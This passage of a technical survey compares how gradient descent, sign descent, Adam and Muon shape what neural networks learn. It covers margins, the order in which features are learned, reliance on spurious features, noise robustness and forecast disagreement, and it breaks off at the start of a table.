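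GD gives the weaker feature almost no weight here, whereas in the linear model it kept the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Sign descent moves a and b by equal amounts, so the effective weights stay equal, as before. The two classifiers disagree on about a quarter of inputs drawn uniformly from all directions, compared with a tenth in the linear model.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

The margin theorems carry over to networks in a weaker form. A network is homogeneous if multiplying every weight by α multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$, for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers qualifies if it has no biases and no skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer. The two-weight network above has L = 2. The margin now divides by the norm of the weights raised to the power L:

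$$\gamma(\theta)=\min_i\frac{y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, study steepest descent with infinitely small steps, under any norm. They prove that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training label is right, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. They also prove that any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

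$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1\ \text{for every } i.$$

An exact solution to this problem would give the largest possible margin. The KKT conditions are a first-order test for a solution, like checking that a derivative is zero. In a network, unlike in a linear model, points that are not solutions can also satisfy these conditions.

The two-weight network has such a point. With the Euclidean norm, the problem is to minimize $a^2+b^2$ subject to $2a^2+b^2\ge1$. One KKT point uses only the first feature, with $a^2=1/2$ and $b=0$, and has a margin of 2. Another uses only the second feature, with $a=0$ and $b=1$, and has a margin of 1. The second point is not even a local optimum, because raising $a$ slightly and lowering $b$ as far as the constraint allows would reduce the norm. The reduction is proportional to $a^2$, so a first-order test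 does not detect it. GD ends there if $a$ starts at exactly zero, because the gradient for $a$ is then also zero. The two points give opposite labels to the input $(1,-1.5)$.

Random starting weights are never exactly zero, but Tsilivis and colleagues cite networks in which other KKT points are not local optima. So the norm determines only a set of candidate end points, and the starting weights and early training determine which one training reaches.

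Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to optimizers with momentum. Adam without its stabilizer approaches KKT points for the max-norm. Exact Muon does so for the largest singular value found in any of the weight matrices. When Muon trains the matrices $W_k$ and Adam the remaining weights u, the norm is

$$\|\theta\|=\max\left\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\,\max_k\|W_k\|_{\mathrm{spectral}},\ \|u\|_\infty\right\},$$

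where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_M$ are the two base learning rates. Changing the ratio of the learning rates therefore changes which margin the pair of optimizers favors, even if both update rules stay the same.

These proofs need more assumptions than the one for steepest descent. The direction of the weights must converge, with a margin above zero. The learning rate must fall at a suitable speed. For a two-layer linear network, it must fall faster than $1/\sqrt t$, but slowly enough for the steps to add up to infinity. The network must also be smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. Whether the theorem holds for ReLU networks in general is an open question. Gronich and Vardi trained networks with both kinds of unit to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and their results were consistent with the theorem in both cases, with each optimizer reaching a larger margin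 in its own norm than optimizers built on other norms did.

The stabilizer ε matters here in the same way as in linear models. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small network on two kinds of digit using Adam with its usual ε. After the network had fitted the data, training first increased the max-norm margin. It switched to increasing the Euclidean margin only once the loss had fallen below about 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing.

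### Two boundaries for three clusters

KKT conditions reveal little about which features a network has learned. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues instead calculate the direction of every hidden neuron for one family of data sets. In one of these data sets, half the examples are negative and form a cluster around (−5, 0). The positive examples are split evenly between clusters around (3, 4) and (3, −4). All three clusters have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each direction.

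The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the second also helps, because examples far above or below the horizontal axis are more likely to be positive. With little noise, the best rule is to predict positive when $2x_1+|x_2|>0$. The boundary of this rule has a corner at the origin and slants left above and below it, and more noise rounds off the corner.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

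$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\max(0,\;w_k^\top x).$$

Vasudeva and colleagues simplify training to make the analysis tractable. The output weights $a_k$ stay fixed, half at +1 and half at −1, and training changes only the $w_k$. The gradients are averages over the whole population instead of a finite training set. The loss is linear, −y f(x), so an example keeps the same influence however well the network classifies it. GD takes infinitely small steps, and sign descent, which has no momentum, stands in for Adam.

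A neuron is active on an input if $w^\top x\ge0$. Only the inputs that activate it contribute to its gradient, so GD moves a neuron with output weight +1 in the direction

$$v(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(w^\top x\ge 0)\;y\,x\big],$$

and a neuron with output weight −1 in the opposite direction. Under the theorems' conditions, the first coordinate of v is always positive. The second has the same sign as the neuron's own second coordinate, because a neuron that points upward responds more to the upper positive cluster than to the lower one.

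When σ = 4 and a neuron with output weight +1 points up at 45 degrees, the formula gives v ≈ (1.49, 0.49), which is only 18 degrees above the horizontal. GD therefore turns the neuron downward. As it turns, the two positive clusters activate it more equally, and v also moves closer to the horizontal. Near the horizontal, the angle of v is about half that of the neuron, and the neuron's angle halves each time the training time quadruples. Sign descent replaces both coordinates of v with +1, so the neuron stays at 45 degrees.

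GD brings every neuron with output weight +1 to the direction (1, 0), and every neuron with output weight −1 to (−1, 0). The first group responds only when $x_1$ is positive and the second only when it is negative. The network therefore predicts the sign of $x_1$, and its decision boundary is a vertical line.

Sign descent produces three groups of neurons:

- Those with output weight +1 that start above the horizontal axis end at 45 degrees, along (1, 1).
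- Those with output weight +1 that start below it end along (1, −1).
- Those with output weight −1 end along (−1, 0). Their first coordinate falls at every step, while the second keeps stepping back and forth across zero.

In a wide network with random starting directions, these groups contain a quarter, a quarter and a half of the neurons. The output is then proportional to

$$\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,x_1-x_2)-2\max(0,-x_1),$$

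which is positive exactly when $3x_1+|x_2|>0$. This boundary bends in the right direction, though not by the ideal amount, since the best low-noise rule has a 2 in place of the 3. Sign descent gives 3 wherever the theorem applies, because moving the clusters changes the sizes of the gradient's coordinates but not their signs.

We can calculate the error rates for these three clusters directly. With σ = 2, the linear boundary misclassifies 3.7% of new examples and the bent one 1.7%. With σ = 4, the rates are about 17% and 15%. With σ = 8, both are about 31%. With still more noise, the linear boundary is better because the two positive clusters blur into one.

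Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the bent boundary has the lower error when the noise is small enough, which means σ of at most 2.5 for these cluster centers. Their proof that sign descent reaches the bent boundary requires σ between about 2.7 and 5, so the two theorems never apply to the same data set when all the clusters are equally noisy. This gap seems to be a limitation of the proofs. The calculation for σ = 4, where the first theorem does not apply, still gives the bent boundary a lower error. In their simulation at a noise level equivalent to σ = 1.3, which is below the second theorem's range, Adam's neurons still settled in the same three directions.

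A separate theorem covers momentum, but only for clusters without noise. Each cluster is then a single point, and some neurons are active only on the upper positive point. These neurons turn toward that point even under GD. For the centers above, about 30% of the neurons with output weight +1 remain tilted under GD, compared with 59% under both sign descent and Adam with very long averages. The optimizers still learn different functions, but the functions differ less than they do with noisy clusters.

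### One component at a time, or all at once

A deep linear network has several layers with no nonlinearity, such as ReLU, between them. It can compute only linear functions, and its training can be worked out exactly, but its weights still multiply each other as they do in other deep networks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) uses such networks to compare GD with spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum and with an exact singular value decomposition. The paper credits the GD result to earlier work by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, and the spectral descent result to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025).

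The network has two layers and trains on squared error. Its inputs are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. The matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs has singular values s₁, s₂, .... Each singular value belongs to a component, which pairs one input direction with one output direction, and measures how strongly the input direction predicts the output direction. Training starts from tiny weights that are already aligned with these components.

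Let c be the strength of a component in the network's current function. It starts near zero and should reach s. The component passes through one weight in each layer, and each weight equals $\sqrt c$. Under GD, each weight grows in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − c. This gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2c\,(s-c),\qquad c(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{c_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

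where $c_0$ is the starting strength and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The curve stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Spectral descent gives every direction with a nonzero gradient the same step size. Both weights of every component therefore grow at speed 1 until the component fits, so

$$c(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

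A component finishes at time $\sqrt s$, which means that the weakest finishes first. With two components of strength 4 and 1, and a starting strength of 0.0001, the formulas give:

| Optimizer | s = 4 learned at | s = 1 learned at | Strengths when the first is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD (to 99%) | t = 1.9 | t = 6.9 | 3.96 and 0.004 |
| Spectral descent | t = 2 | t = 1 | 1 and 1 |

The times in different rows are not comparable because the two optimizers take steps of different sizes, but each row shows the order of learning. GD nearly finishes learning the strong component before the weak one reaches half a percent of its final strength. Spectral descent builds both at the same speed, so the strong component takes longer to reach its greater final strength.

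GD slows down between learning the two components because it passes near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss is not at its minimum. The loss, half the sum of the squared errors $(s-c)^2$, begins at 8.5, falls to about 0.5 by t = 1.9, and hardly changes until after t = 3. During this plateau, the network computes a simpler function than the one that fits the data, with one component instead of two. Dragutinović and colleagues regard this gradual increase in complexity as a form of simplicity bias and show that spectral descent lacks it.

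Sign descent also moves a weight by a full step even when its gradient is tiny. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) analyzes how such methods escape saddle points in deeper versions of the network with weights a and b, where each input feature passes through its own chain of weights.

GD learns these components in sequence because the layers' weights are multiplied together. In a single-layer linear model with the same inputs, GD starting from zero gives $c(t)=s(1-e^{-t})$, so all the components finish together. With spectral descent, adding layers instead brings the components' finishing times closer together. Each component takes a time proportional to $s^{1/L}$ with L layers, so the component with s = 4 takes four times as long as the one with s = 1 in a single layer, twice as long in two, and 1.4 times as long in four.

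A single-layer model can still learn in sequence under GD if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues show this for data in which some classes are rarer than others, and rare classes correspond to weak components. In one of their examples, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. By the time each method has learned half of the rarest class's component, GD has learned 74% of the most common class's component and spectral descent only 38%. For a sufficiently rare class, they prove that spectral descent has a lower loss than GD on that class, and on average over the classes, until it has fitted the class completely. This advantage remains when GD also takes steps of a fixed length, so step size alone does not explain it.

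These solutions assume infinitely small steps. With steps of ordinary size, spectral descent can overshoot. When it has learned a component almost perfectly, only a small error remains, but equalizing the singular values turns that error into a full-sized step. Dragutinović and colleagues found that the component's strength then oscillates around the right value, and that adding momentum did not stop the oscillation.

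### Attention heads

The same contrast appears in a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture of most language models. Each attention head in a transformer combines information from different positions in a sequence. The simplified version uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, the nonlinear step that normally turns the match between two positions into a weight.

In the theorem by Dragutinović and colleagues, the model has to infer a rule from examples within a sequence. Each sequence has a new w and contains pairs (x, y) with $y=w^\top x$, followed by an x whose y the model predicts by estimating w from the pairs. The inputs vary by different amounts λ in different directions, and each head learns to handle one direction.

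A head multiplies together three sets of weights, called its query, key and value. In the theorem, all three start at the same tiny size ε and stay equal in size as they change. When this shared size, v, is small, GD increases it at a rate of $\lambda^2v^2$, so the head makes almost no progress for a time of about $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$ and then learns quickly. With ε = 0.01, this delay is about 6 units of time for a head for a direction with λ = 4 and about 100 for one with λ = 1, so GD learns one head at a time. Halving ε doubles both delays.

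Spectral descent increases v at speed 1 in every head. If the sequences are long, each head finishes at time $\lambda^{-1/3}$, which is 0.63 for λ = 4 and 1 for λ = 1. The starting size has almost no effect. The head for the stronger direction finishes first this time because it needs smaller weights.

The proof assumes as many heads as directions, with each head starting aligned with its own direction. This assumption is easier to justify for GD, because small random weights tend to align with the strongest direction early in training. Spectral descent grows all directions equally, so it doesn't produce that alignment. The heads still grew together in simulations without the assumption.

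### Different end points or a different order

In the three-cluster problem, GD and sign descent approach different functions, and longer training does not remove the difference. In the deep linear network, both optimizers end with every c equal to s, so they learn the same function. The two optimizers in the linear attention theorem also reach the same final weights. In the last two cases, only the order of learning differs, so the choice of optimizer affects the result only if training stops early.

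If training stops early, the two optimizers can still produce very different functions, even at the same loss. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, GD reaches a loss of 0.5 when it has learned strengths of about 4 and 0, while spectral descent reaches the same loss with strengths of 3 and 1. The GD network gives the right output for an input along the stronger direction but almost nothing for one along the weaker direction. The spectral descent network gives three quarters of the correct output along the stronger direction and the right output along the weaker one.

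The order in which a network learns features can also determine its final function, if more than one function fits the data. When the two-weight network trains with squared error on the input (2, 1) with target 5, any weights with $2a^2+b^2=5$ fit perfectly. If both weights start at 0.01, GD increases $a$ so much faster than $b$ that the first feature fits the target almost alone. The error is then zero, so $b$ stops growing, and the effective weights $a^2$ and $b^2$ stay at about 2.49 and 0.016. Sign descent ends with both effective weights at 5/3. For the input (1, −1), the network trained with GD predicts 2.48 and the one trained with sign descent predicts 0, and further training changes neither prediction.

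The deep linear theorems rule out this outcome because they assume data that only one function fits best. With real networks, many functions usually fit the data, so an early lead for one feature could become permanent.

An experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues separates the effects of early and late training. They labelled random inputs with a small network that had few nonzero weights, then trained larger networks on those labels. One of the optimizers they compared was coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient and so favors solutions with few nonzero weights. In some runs, they trained with GD until the network predicted every training label correctly, then switched to coordinate descent or sign descent. Switching to coordinate descent improved accuracy on new inputs only marginally, and far less than using it from the beginning. Switching to sign descent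 left accuracy the same or slightly worse. In this task, the optimizer's main effect on accuracy came before the network had fitted the training data, a period that the margin theorems do not cover.

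## Experiments in which features compete

Two features compete when each predicts the labels in the training data well. A network can fit the data with either feature or a mixture of the two. Researchers can't tell from the training loss which it uses, so they test the network on examples where the two features predict different labels.

Waterbirds, a standard dataset of photographs, follows this design, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The bird is the core feature, and the background is spurious because most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water and most landbirds over land. Bird and background divide the photographs into four groups, and worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. If the background matched the bird in 95% of photographs, a model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time, but its worst-group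 accuracy would be 0%.

A network may also contain information about a feature without using it in its answers. To check for this, researchers retrain only the last layer, using data where the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label. The accuracy after retraining, called decoded accuracy, indicates how much the earlier layers have learned about the core feature.

### Spurious features that are easy to learn

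Vasudeva and colleagues used this design to test whether Adam relies less than SGD on simple features, as their theorem about three clusters suggests. In one experiment, they added a 2 × 2 pixel patch to images of handwritten digits from MNIST, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. They trained a two-layer network to separate zeros from the other digits, which it could do using either the patch or the digit. They swapped the colours in the test images, so a network that used only the patch would get every label wrong.

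The SGD network labelled 66.6% of the test images correctly and the Adam network 86%, with both runs stopped at a training loss of 0.005. Both scores are far above zero, so even the SGD network relied heavily on the digits. A linear model trained on the same task agreed with the SGD network on 95.5% of the test images and with the Adam network on 84%. This fits the theorem, in which GD learns a straight boundary and sign descent a bent one. But the experiment used only one learning rate for each optimizer, and the scores are reported without any measure of variation between runs.

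The Dominoes data set makes the core feature much harder to learn. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a photograph of a car or a truck in its bottom half. The vehicle always determines the label, while the digit matches it in 95% of the training images. Vasudeva and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with five random seeds per optimizer. The worst-group accuracies were:

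| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Original images, last layer retrained | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Random guessing would give about 50% in every group, so both networks relied mainly on the digit. The test with the digit blacked out confirms this, because a network that ignores the vehicle gives every such image the same label and so scores 0% on one of the two classes. Adam's advantage is clearest after retraining, which shows that both networks had learned a good deal about vehicles. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, both networks scored close to 0% on the original images, but decoded accuracy was 71% for Adam and 60% for SGD. A larger network, ResNet-34, gave similar results.

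These gaps are hard to interpret because Vasudeva and colleagues list only one starting learning rate for each optimizer, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, and do not match the training losses. Some of SGD's deficit could come from a learning rate that was too low.

They were more careful with an artificial task, where they searched for the best learning rate for each optimizer and compared networks at matched loss. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, all +1 or −1. The core feature combines eight of them: the label is +1 if

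$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\ge 0,$$

and −1 otherwise. The spurious feature is one of the other numbers, which matches the label in 90% of examples. After training a small three-layer network, they retrained its last layer to predict each feature in turn and measured the correlation between prediction and feature, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
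| Correlation with the core feature | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with the spurious feature | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The gap depends on the scale of the starting weights. These figures come from the largest scale tested, where Adam's test accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher. At three smaller scales, its lead was between 1.7 and 3.1 points.

The training curves also show how the learned features changed during training, which the theorems do not cover. Both networks learned the spurious feature early. As training went on, the Adam network mostly replaced it with the core feature, while the SGD network kept it. The Adam network's correlation with the core feature rose to 0.95 by the end of training, while the SGD network's stayed at 0.51. On this task, stopping early would have hidden part of the difference between the two optimizers.

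### Benchmarks for spurious features

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimizers on four standard benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "not" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and mentions of gender, race or religion are spurious. They started from networks already trained on large collections of images or text, and averaged the results over four runs.

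| Data set | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

The two image benchmarks provide no evidence of a difference between Adam and SGD. Adam leads in the worst group by 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.6 on CelebA, but its results vary between runs by about 2.6 points on each. The tuning also favored Adam, since Vasudeva and colleagues took SGD's settings from earlier work but tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Adam.

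On the language benchmarks, the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. However, SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments is also almost 11 points lower, so the SGD model may have learned the task less well. Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SGD on the language data. MultiNLI is the best evidence of the four, because average accuracy differs by only 1.6 points while worst-group accuracy differs by 12.8. Even there, the models were not compared at equal loss. For each optimizer, they chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the spurious feature in advance.

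### When the core feature is stronger

Training with SGD can also produce the network that relies less on a spurious feature. Dragutinović and colleagues showed this with another version of MNIST, in which every training image has one extra bright pixel. The pixel's position depends on the digit, so a network could learn all ten labels from the position alone. Some test images lack the pixel, and others have it in the position for a different digit, such as a 3 with the pixel for 2. A network that labels this image "3" is using the digit's shape, while one that labels it "2" is using the pixel.

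The experiment used a small convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns, and trained it with each optimizer at the best learning rate found in a search. The SGD network relied almost entirely on the digit for much of training. It began to depend on the pixel only around the time its accuracy on plain digits peaked, whereas the Muon network depended on both features earlier. By the end, when the two features conflicted, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network more often followed the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD on plain digits.

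This difference seems to last. SGD's preference for the digit remained stable when training ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 10. Retraining only the last layer showed that both networks carried full information about both features throughout training, so they differed in which feature they used.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain the curves with the theory of deep linear networks, in which GD learns components in order of strength and spectral descent learns them all at the same speed. They assign each feature i a strength $s_i(t)$ that grows in the same way as a component, and convert it into a "presence":

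$$p_i(t)=s_i(t)\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\max_t s_i(t)},\ \frac{1}{s_1(t)+s_2(t)}\right).$$

The second term makes the features compete because it keeps their total presence at or below 1. We can apply the formula to the earlier example by giving the digit a strength of 4 and the pixel a strength of 1. When GD has learned the digit, the digit's presence is 0.99 and the pixel's is 0.001. When spectral descent has learned the pixel, both features have reached a strength of 1. The digit's presence is then 0.25 and the pixel's is 0.5. The pixel has more influence at this point, even though it is the weaker feature, because it is already fully learned.

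But the formula gives final values of 0.8 and 0.2 for both optimizers if both end with the same strengths, as they do in a deep linear network. So it explains the order of learning but not why the trained networks still differ. A likely reason is that either feature alone can fit the labels here, so a feature that is stronger early in training can stay stronger, as happened in the two-weight network.

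The most informative experiment varied the brightness of the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on plain digits than Muon, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel became brighter. The same reversal occurred on test images where the pixel and digit conflicted when only 90% or 95% of training images had the pixel. These comparisons use each run's peak accuracy, which researchers can find only if they have test images that separate the features. For the pixel of standard brightness, though, SGD's advantage on conflicting images lasted to the end of training.

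### How both results can be right

The two groups disagree about which optimizer handles spurious features better, but a single explanation fits both sets of experiments. Networks trained with SGD rely mainly on whichever feature is easier to learn at first, while those trained with Adam or Muon rely on the features more evenly. SGD therefore does better when the core feature is easier to learn and worse when the spurious feature is.

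The two-weight network with score $a^2x_1+b^2x_2$ shows how sharp the reversal can be. Suppose the core feature $x_1$ has size 2 and the spurious feature $x_2$ has size s, and the network trains with squared error on this one example, with target 5. Both weights again start at 0.01. Under GD, b grows by a factor of $k^{s/2}$ while a grows by a factor of k, and sign descent keeps them equal. We can then calculate how much of the final output comes from the spurious feature:

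| Size of the spurious feature | Share under GD | Share under sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 67% |

Doubling the spurious feature from 2 to 4 makes GD depend on it almost completely, but affects sign descent only moderately. Muon should behave like sign descent here, because Dragutinović and colleagues note that spectral descent and sign descent follow the same path in networks where each feature has its own chain of weights.

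In the experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, the spurious features were generally the easier ones. A handwritten 0 or 1 is easier to recognize than a truck, and a single number is simpler than a rule about eight numbers. The faint pixel was harder for SGD to pick up than the digit.

This explanation would be circular if the only way to tell which feature is stronger were to see which one SGD learns first. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly measure strength in a real network. Changing the pixel's brightness avoids the problem because it strengthens one feature without changing anything else. No one has done the same for the language benchmarks in these experiments, so the claim that negation words are "stronger" than the meaning of a sentence remains a guess.

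### Structure shared between tasks

A solution that works in general can also compete with one that treats each case separately. Dragutinović and colleagues test this with a linear network that has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must turn each number into a fixed output vector that is the same at every destination. Each source has its own first layer and each destination its own last layer, but all signals pass through one shared middle layer.

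Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of source and destination. Source 1 is paired with destinations 1 and 2, source 2 with destinations 2 and 3, and so on around a ring. A network can fit these pairs by translating every source's code into a common internal code that all the destinations can use, which makes the other 35 pairs work as well. It can also learn the 14 pairs more or less separately, because the shared layer is large enough to hold them all.

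Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35 pairs, while the network trained with spectral descent did poorly on them. The shared layer had about four significant singular values after SGD, one for each number, and many more after spectral descent.

SGD favors the common code because every training pair contributes to its gradient. This larger gradient makes it grow faster than the separate solutions, which each serve a single pair, so it fits the data before they have developed. Spectral descent removes this head start by equalizing the singular values of each update. Both networks have almost no training error, so unequal fit and early stopping cannot explain the result. The result does depend on the task being small and the network being linear.

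Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The data are sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers with a fixed skip. A skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then 1 again. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested it on −2. With SGD, the model predicted the new skip nearly as well as the skip of 2 from training. Models trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW learned the training skips but did badly on the new one. The SGD model relied more on one head than on the other, while the Muon model used both about equally.

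The result held with three or four heads per layer, and when they left out −1 instead of −2. But SGD lost its advantage when they made the model more like a real language model. When they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting words, models trained with either optimizer failed to predict the new skip. The same happened when they added layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, or the fully connected layers that normally follow attention. SGD also had trouble when they made each head smaller. The effect can therefore occur with attention, but the transformer experiment gives little reason to expect it in large language models.

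They also tried to help the other optimizers find the shared solution. Neither more weight decay nor introducing the skips one at a time made a difference to Muon. AdamW did better on the new skip when they let it update one head at a time, starting with a few weights and gradually adding more, but only at some learning rates. Because this experiment imposes SGD's order of learning on a different optimizer, it supports their view that the order in which the parts of a network learn is what matters.

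### Sensitivity to irrelevant patterns

Some features of the inputs have no bearing on the label, and the training data then place little restriction on how a network responds to them. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, studied this freedom with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven sets of images. They searched over learning rates for each optimizer, trained three networks with each, and then added random noise to the test images. These are their results for three of the data sets, with a different level of noise for each:

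| Data set | Clean images: SGD, Adam, RMSProp | Noisy images: SGD, Adam, RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs) | 89.4%, 89.8%, 89.8% | 67.2%, 29.1%, 28.3% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 90.2%, 90.7%, 90.5% | 68.7%, 58.5%, 61.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1%, 96.5%, 96.4% | 93.8%, 91.5%, 91.9% |

Networks trained with the three optimizers did equally well on clean images, but the SGD networks tolerated noise better, by a margin that varied greatly between data sets. The SGD networks also usually did better when Ma and colleagues made small changes to the images designed to mislead the network, although RMSProp networks sometimes matched them on the weakest changes. Adding momentum to SGD had little effect.

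Ma and colleagues traced the difference to fine patterns in the images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image, while high-frequency patterns vary from one pixel to the next. When the researchers removed more than half of these components from the training images, starting with the highest frequencies, the resulting networks still classified the original test images almost as well, so they had little need for the high frequencies. The researchers then divided the frequencies into ten bands and added the same amount of noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band harmed all the networks about equally. Noise in higher bands had little effect on the SGD networks but often greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with the other two optimizers.

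The two-weight linear model from the first section shows how this can happen. After training on the input (2, 1) with target 5, GD has weights (2, 1) and sign descent has (5/3, 5/3). The direction (1, −2) is perpendicular to the input, so the training data contain nothing along it. Unlike GD, sign descent can change the weights along this direction. If noise moves the input by (0.1, −0.2), GD still predicts 5, while sign descent predicts 4.83.

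Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model with three frequencies, one of them absent from the data. GD leaves the weight on the absent frequency at its random starting value, and sign descent adds to it. The most harmful small change to an input then causes a larger error after sign descent than after GD, by about 15% in their simulation.

The effect is less clear in deep networks. Ma and colleagues calculated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the network's output can change per unit change in its input. SGD had the lowest bound on all seven data sets. On CIFAR100, however, its bound was only about 4% lower than Adam's, while its average accuracy on altered images was 10 points higher, so the bound can't account for much of the accuracy gap.

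Other training choices can shrink the difference. Ma and colleagues left out batch normalization, a common technique that rescales signals using the statistics of each batch. When they restored it, the gap between SGD and Adam on noisy CIFAR10 images fell from 10 points to 4, and every network became less robust. The gap was under 3 points when they trained only the final layers of a large image transformer, and under 2 points on noisy speech recordings.

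Adam did worse than SGD on noise but better on Dominoes and the artificial task with 50 numbers. Both results would make sense if Adam makes a network rely on more features of the input. Some of those features would be useful, like the trucks, while others would only make the network sensitive to noise. Neither group tested this directly by measuring both kinds of reliance in the same networks.

### Equal errors and different forecasts

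In the experiments above, researchers knew which features competed because they had built the data or chosen a benchmark for that purpose. Cortesi and colleagues instead compared SGD, Adam and Muon on an ordinary forecasting task, predicting how much a stock's price will fluctuate the next day from its fluctuations over the previous 100 days. They used four architectures and 564,795 test observations from S&P 500 companies.

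For simple fully connected networks, the average distance between the forecasts of an Adam run and a Muon run was 0.054, compared with 0.040 between two Adam runs and 0.012 between two Muon runs. The ratio R, defined in the first section, is therefore 2.08. The stricter ratio, which divides by the larger within-optimizer distance, is 1.35. The stricter ratio was also clearly above 1 for convolutional networks and for LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time. For transformers it was 1.08, too close to 1 to distinguish the effect of changing the optimizer from that of changing the random seed.

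The differences were easier to detect when both optimizers had the same starting weights and the same batches. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimizers' forecasts then differed from each other 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either optimizer did. The exception was again Adam against Muon on transformers. The distance between two optimizers' forecasts was 5% to 17% of the typical forecasting error, while their errors differed in size by less than 0.7%.

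To see what the networks had learned, Cortesi and colleagues varied the value for the most recent day and kept the other 99 at their average. The response curves of convolutional networks trained with different optimizers had different shapes, especially for large shocks, even though the three networks tested had squared errors within about 2% of one another. The researchers also estimated how much each past day contributed to the forecasts. LSTMs trained with Adam depended mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to a band of earlier days. This pattern comes from 13 runs per optimizer, so it isn't the result of a single unusual random seed.

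These differences could matter to someone who trades on the forecasts. Cortesi and colleagues ranked stocks by predicted volatility each day and built portfolios from the rankings. Two fully connected networks gave nearly the same return relative to risk, with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411 before trading costs, but one required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. The calculation includes years that the networks trained on, so it does not test how the portfolios would perform in future. SGD led to the least trading for convolutional networks and LSTMs, and Muon did for fully connected networks.

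The data give no reason to call any of these functions the right one. A plain linear regression forecast about as well as the networks, and a linear model using weekly, monthly and quarterly averages did slightly better than all of them. The networks seem to differ mainly in ways that have little effect on accuracy.

We also cannot attribute all of the difference to the update rules. For the fully connected networks, the best settings found in the search had a weight decay of 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon. Giving both runs the same starting weights and batches does not remove the effect of the different weight decays.

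## Test accuracy and agreement between predictions

Most comparisons of optimizers report only the trained networks' accuracy. Wilson and colleagues designed an artificial task on which adaptive methods learn a nearly useless classifier, and they also ran experiments on four ordinary tasks. One was to classify CIFAR10 photographs, and another was to predict the next character in *War and Peace*. In the other two, different networks learned to divide sentences into nested phrases. Researchers often cite these four experiments as evidence that Adam generalizes worse than SGD.

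Wilson and colleagues trained each network five times per optimizer. They searched over the initial learning rate and ways of lowering it during training, and left nearly all other settings at their defaults.

| Task and measure | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
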